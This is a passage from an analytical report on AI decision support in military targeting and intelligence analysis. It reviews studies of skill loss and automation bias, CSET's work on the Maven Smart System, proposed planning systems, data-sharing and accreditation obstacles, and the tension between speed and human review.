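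Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second experiment, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and those who had it lost access without warning for the last three problems. They solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked without it throughout. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People had worked on fractions for only about 15 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about years of professional work.

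Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), however, describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mostly to people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

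Together, the studies give more reason to worry about people delegating their thinking than about AI itself. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people's scores with AI help led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. A manager could therefore miss a loss of skill in an office that produces polished, AI-assisted reports.

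### Approving a fluent draft

Suppose the AI's draft on the missile brigade arrives an hour before the policymaker's briefing. According to the draft, the brigade is probably on its annual exercise, and the sources cited are the photo, the phone call and the road closures. The analyst opens all three sources, finds that they are real, fixes a clumsy phrase and approves the draft. But the draft left out the secondhand warning of an attack, which the analyst could not have discovered by checking the citations.

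CSET has not written about this situation. The table applies its reasoning to some flaws that such a draft might have.

| Flaw in the draft | Why a hurried analyst accepts it | Step that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It presents secondhand information as firsthand | The source is real and the facts are correct | Compare the wording with the original report |
| It leaves out the warning | Every sentence that remains is true | A colleague searches the reporting before reading the draft |
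| It repeats an assumption in the analyst's question | The conclusion is the one the analyst expected | Ask again with neutral wording, and assign someone to argue for an attack |
| It states too much confidence | The prose is clear and calm | The analyst writes down a likelihood and confidence level before opening the draft |

Analysts who train on planted errors need the most practice with omissions, because an omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. All of these steps take time, so an agency has to subtract the time spent on checking from the time saved on drafting.

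Debora Pfaff of National Intelligence University expects analysts under time pressure to accept AI content uncritically. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, the June 2026 article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff makes five proposals:

- Mark which parts of a product came from AI, and describe the prompts.
- Require dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis.
- Use several AI models along with human judgment, so that they don't all push analysts toward the same answer.
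- Teach analysts about the limits of AI.
- Keep audit logs, add validation steps, and review cases in which AI led to a mistaken judgment.

The training and the audits overlap with CSET's advice to the military. Marking goes beyond that advice. It would help a reviewer tell whether the analyst or the AI first concluded that the brigade was on an exercise, though it would help less once nearly every paragraph was marked. It also wouldn't show what the AI had left out, so the requirement for dissent would probably catch more of the serious errors.

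Pfaff also worries about junior analysts, who learn analytical thinking through discussion with mentors. If AI co-authorship reduces that discussion, an agency could have fewer people able to review. The programming experiment gives this concern some support, though none of its participants were analysts.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that human checking can be relied on so heavily. Khlaaf says having a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation." If a model has drawn on thousands of data points, a person can't go through them all to find out whether its answer is wrong. Khlaaf also calls LLMs highly inaccurate in safety-critical uses. That criticism is weaker for newer models, but better accuracy doesn't help a person check thousands of data points, and it may make people less watchful.

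In CSET's automation bias report, subtitled *The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop*, Kahn and colleagues say that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. They recommend better training, design and certification. Their cases include accidents where these were missing or poor, but none in which an organization introduced them and then had fewer accidents. Tesla's recall comes closest, but its effect was still unclear when they wrote.

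Khlaaf's objection concerns the limit on how much a person can read, which no certificate changes. The objection is strongest when an AI has searched a huge archive and reports that it found nothing alarming. It is much weaker when the AI has summarized four reports, because an analyst can read them all. For the archive search, an agency would have to test the tool itself, for example by hiding known warnings among the files and counting how many the tool finds.

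## Field and process studies of speed, staffing and data

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is CSET's closest look at an AI-DSS in use. It examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys abroad at short notice, built a working version of MSS with the Pentagon and their contractors. The research team interviewed people from all three groups between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps was a formal partner in the study and shared data from MSS, which gave the researchers unusual access but also meant they were studying a partner's success.

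The corps refined MSS in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practiced finding possible targets, identifying them, discarding any they could not lawfully strike, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds. MSS gave the corps satellite images that Army fire planners could not otherwise easily get, and its computer vision software marked images for intelligence analysts to check. Soldiers also used MSS to send each request up the chain of command, pass approved targets to a firing unit and record the damage.

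### Twenty people and 2,000

The study's best-known claim, made in two sentences, is that the corps used MSS to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's "time-critical targeting cell", which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members." Probasco gives no source for the comparison and doesn't define "performance."

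The comparison holds very little constant. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets about two decades later, with newer satellites, networks and computers. The headcounts may not cover the same jobs, because the 2,000 could include people who supported the Iraq cell from elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped build MSS, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, but Probasco doesn't say whether the 20 include any of them.

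The claim has grown as people have repeated it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 did work that had required 2,000, although CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes Chad Wahlquist of Palantir, the main company behind MSS, calling the 2,000 staff members "intelligence officers."

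Probasco also doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of better software and data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, which produced MSS, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analyzing it, according to CSIS. If that were literally true, and software removed all the gathering but left the analysis as slow as before, 60 people could do the work of 2,000. Software that recognized objects in images would only have to account for the drop from 60 to 20. This is a guess based on Cukor's rough percentages, but it suggests that most of the gain could have come from putting the data in one place.

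Probasco describes a system built on computer vision, so the figure is not evidence about LLMs. Later accounts credit LLMs with higher speed. According to GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had LLMs and 5,000 afterward. These numbers don't show how many of the targets were correct.

Probasco gives no error rate either. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This reflects well on the operators, but it also shows that accuracy varied. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert terrain.

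Army leaders hope that units using MSS will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A cell of 20 people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

### Two proposed systems

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for other military work where an AI-DSS could bring gains of a similar size. They choose two processes that need a lot of data, coordination and people, and that are slow enough to delay an operation. Their sources include military manuals, a 2005 Air Force dissertation, interviews and their own experience. The systems they propose do not exist, although some components may be in development, so the benefits are projections. They report no trial or simulation of either system.

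The first proposal would extend MSS to ammunition resupply, because artillery that fires faster also runs out of shells sooner. Planners now forecast demand, collect stock reports, write an order and arrange deliveries, and they do much of the coordination by voice, email and chat. The stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

The extended MSS would perform all six functions of an AI-DSS. For example, it would compare data on stocks and transport with planned strikes to find the units likely to run short, and keep a draft order ready. A commander would still decide when to send the order.

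The second proposal concerns the air tasking cycle, which sets out which aircraft will strike which targets, with what weapons, and where they will refuel. The cycle takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one author saw it repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks. A couple of dozen known targets had suddenly become urgent, but planners could not fit them in for three or four days.

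| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | None |
| Choose and rank targets | 60 to 36 | One shared record replaces separate spreadsheets and slides |
| Match weapons and aircraft to targets, then schedule them | 48 to 18 | People still choose the weapons, but software gathers the data and drafts the schedule |
| Write the orders | 18 to 12 | Software drafts the orders and people review them |

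When units work from separate spreadsheets, one with an old copy may attack a building that planners have since moved from the target list to the no-strike list. A shared record would reduce that risk without any AI.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that an AI-DSS would speed up steps that take 60 hours of the 72-hour cycle. They seem to have added the lengths of three overlapping stages, because the steps take only 48 hours of elapsed time. They don't estimate how long the whole cycle would take with an AI-DSS. Their most specific projection is that scheduling might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from the 2005 dissertation.

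The paper's main argument that the scheduling would work is that FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve similar problems every day. The mathematics is similar, but delivery companies have good data about their own vehicles and, as the paper acknowledges, UPS doesn't deliver in contested territory.

Very little of this requires an LLM. The study suggests using one for jobs such as drafting instructions for aircrews or preparing versions of documents that allies are allowed to see. It rejects a "massive, likely-to-hallucinate agentic LLM" that tries to do everything. Most of the projected gains come from shared data and scheduling software, so they are little evidence of what an LLM could do for an intelligence analyst.

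### Operational risks

The military knows the flaws of its current processes fairly well, the authors write, but it doesn't yet understand those of an AI-DSS. They list six risks:

- People who hand mental work to AI may think less critically.
- Automation bias may lead them to trust the software over their own experience.
- Leaders who see some steps speed up may cut the time and staff for difficult judgments too, which would also leave a unit less able to cope if the system failed.
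- Officers may stop double-checking information because they assume the system has already done it.
- The training data may not match the battlefield, or the sensors may supply poor or poisoned data.
- The AI may hallucinate or fail in other ways, often without warning. An image classifier can be wrong and still report high confidence.

The first four are mostly about people, so a more accurate model wouldn't remove them and might make some of them worse. The evidence cited for the first is a correlation between handing work to AI and lower critical-thinking scores, which doesn't show that AI caused the lower scores.

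The brief recommends narrow roles for LLMs, well-designed displays, training and certification for operators, and continuous testing. It says AI could either increase or reduce harm to civilians, depending on how well leaders implement and oversee it. The brief makes a case for building and testing these systems, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of the risks are, so it can't establish that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

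### Why data is harder than software

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the software to take significant work, but they consider access to data the bigger obstacle. In one of their examples, a target requires four missiles of a certain type. A squadron has two available pilots and two available aircraft, each of which can carry two of the missiles. Before the software can assign the mission, it needs data on whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile. If only the squadron has their qualification records, someone still has to call the squadron and ask.

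Much of the needed information sits in local spreadsheets, slides and notebooks, whose owners worry that outsiders will misread it or find mistakes. The Pentagon promised 20 years ago to improve data sharing. It has made real progress with data on intelligence, surveillance and the location of its own units, but much less with data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers and pilot qualifications.

The paper makes three recommendations. The Pentagon should first make the data available to AI-DSS, using the authority that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave its AI office in January 2026. Other commands should copy the 18th Airborne Corps's practice of having operators and engineers develop software together, with support from data and evaluation teams. The military should also deploy the new tools in command centers during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback.

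That last recommendation is the riskiest, because a mistake in a real operation can kill people. It fits CSET's 2025 advice only if commanders first decide what a tool may do and make sure its operators are qualified.

### Politics and security approval

*Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report by CSET researchers Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Kahn, examines how AI-DSS could help allies fight together. It covers four uses: a shared picture of the battlefield, targeting, decisions about what information to release to foreign partners, and translation. The last two are close to everyday intelligence work.

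The paper concludes that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, and allies don't fully trust each other or the technology. Some allies also face opposition at home to deals with American vendors such as Palantir, and want AI systems under their own control.

American agencies can have trouble with vendors too. Anthropic's Claude had powered the LLM features of MSS, but in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on the model's use. According to CSIS, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael said that connecting a replacement to classified systems takes a lot of work.

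NATO gave its own version of Maven initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while accreditation on US networks can take 18 months. The time to full approval is probably the fairer comparison.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), another CSET brief, explains why US federal agencies are slow to approve systems. Before an agency can use a system, a senior official has to accept its security risks and issue an authorization to operate. These officials are held accountable for security breaches but not for delays, so they have good reason to be cautious. Carroll looked for baseline data on how long approval takes and found none, so the brief relies on documents, practitioners' accounts and a hypothetical drone program. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months.

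A military system that handles sensitive compartmented information, which usually covers raw intelligence, also needs a separate authorization from the IC. Using the same software for a different mission can require another authorization. Carroll wants approval by one military or IC official to be accepted much more widely, with exceptions for the most sensitive systems, such as nuclear command. Automated AI attacks would continually test each system's defenses. These changes could bring LLMs to analysts sooner, but a security authorization doesn't show whether an LLM's summaries are accurate.

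### Speed and caution

In April 2025, CSET researchers, including Probasco, warned that AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) could lead to hasty or under-resourced decisions. Fifteen months later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco promoted faster planning and smaller staffs. The two positions are compatible if the reductions in time and staff come from clerical work and commanders preserve the time for judgment.

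Suppose a staff has ten hours to prepare a plan, and spends eight collecting data and two weighing the options. If an AI-DSS cuts data collection to one hour and the deadline stays the same, the staff has nine hours to weigh the options. If the commander shortens the deadline to three hours, the staff still has two hours to weigh them, but a two-hour deadline leaves only one.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that a staff could use the saved time either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives, but none of their three recommendations sets a minimum time for review. In wartime, commanders will often have strong reasons to choose speed. According to GZERO Media, Manson says the ability to cross-check is already eroding as MSS speeds up. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people under time pressure can't easily verify an AI-DSS's recommendations.

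Smaller staffs are harder to reconcile with the 2025 warning. Someone who copies figures between spreadsheets may notice one that looks wrong, and 20 people can't take over the work of 2,000 if the software fails. A unit could reassign some of the freed staff to checking, but then it would reduce its staff by less.

Delay can also cause harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for security approval. This is one person's account, but a slower process is not necessarily safer. The case for speed is strongest for gathering data, scheduling and formatting orders, where people can check the result fairly easily, and much weaker for predicting what an enemy will do.

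### What carries over to all-source analysis

CSET doesn't apply these findings to intelligence agencies, so their relevance to all-source analysis is an inference. The finding about data seems to apply, because an LLM can't consider an intercept it can't access. But an agency that restricts a report to protect a human source has a better reason to withhold data than a squadron that is reluctant to share its spreadsheet.

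MSS can limit what people see according to their role and clearance, and an agency could do the same. But in the missile brigade case, an analyst without access to the human source might then get a confident summary that leaves out the warning of an attack.

The corps's way of developing software should carry over as well. Its engineers worked with soldiers in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise where they could quickly see whether a change had worked. Engineers who sat with the brigade's analyst might learn that a summary must distinguish firsthand from secondhand information. They would need the right clearances and would get slower feedback than the corps's engineers did.

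The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work on Maven, but the project later moved money and attention from intelligence analysis to artillery, which caused friction between the two communities. Artillery had the advantage of a clear goal, and the corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting.

The gains in speed carry over least to intelligence analysis. C4ISRNET reports that the corps can now pass a target along in under a minute, which is easy to check by timing it. An intelligence agency could also time how long an analyst takes to write about the brigade, but that wouldn't show whether the judgment was sound. If managers counted reports per analyst, a tool that left out the secondhand warning might even raise the count, because the analyst would have one less contradiction to resolve.
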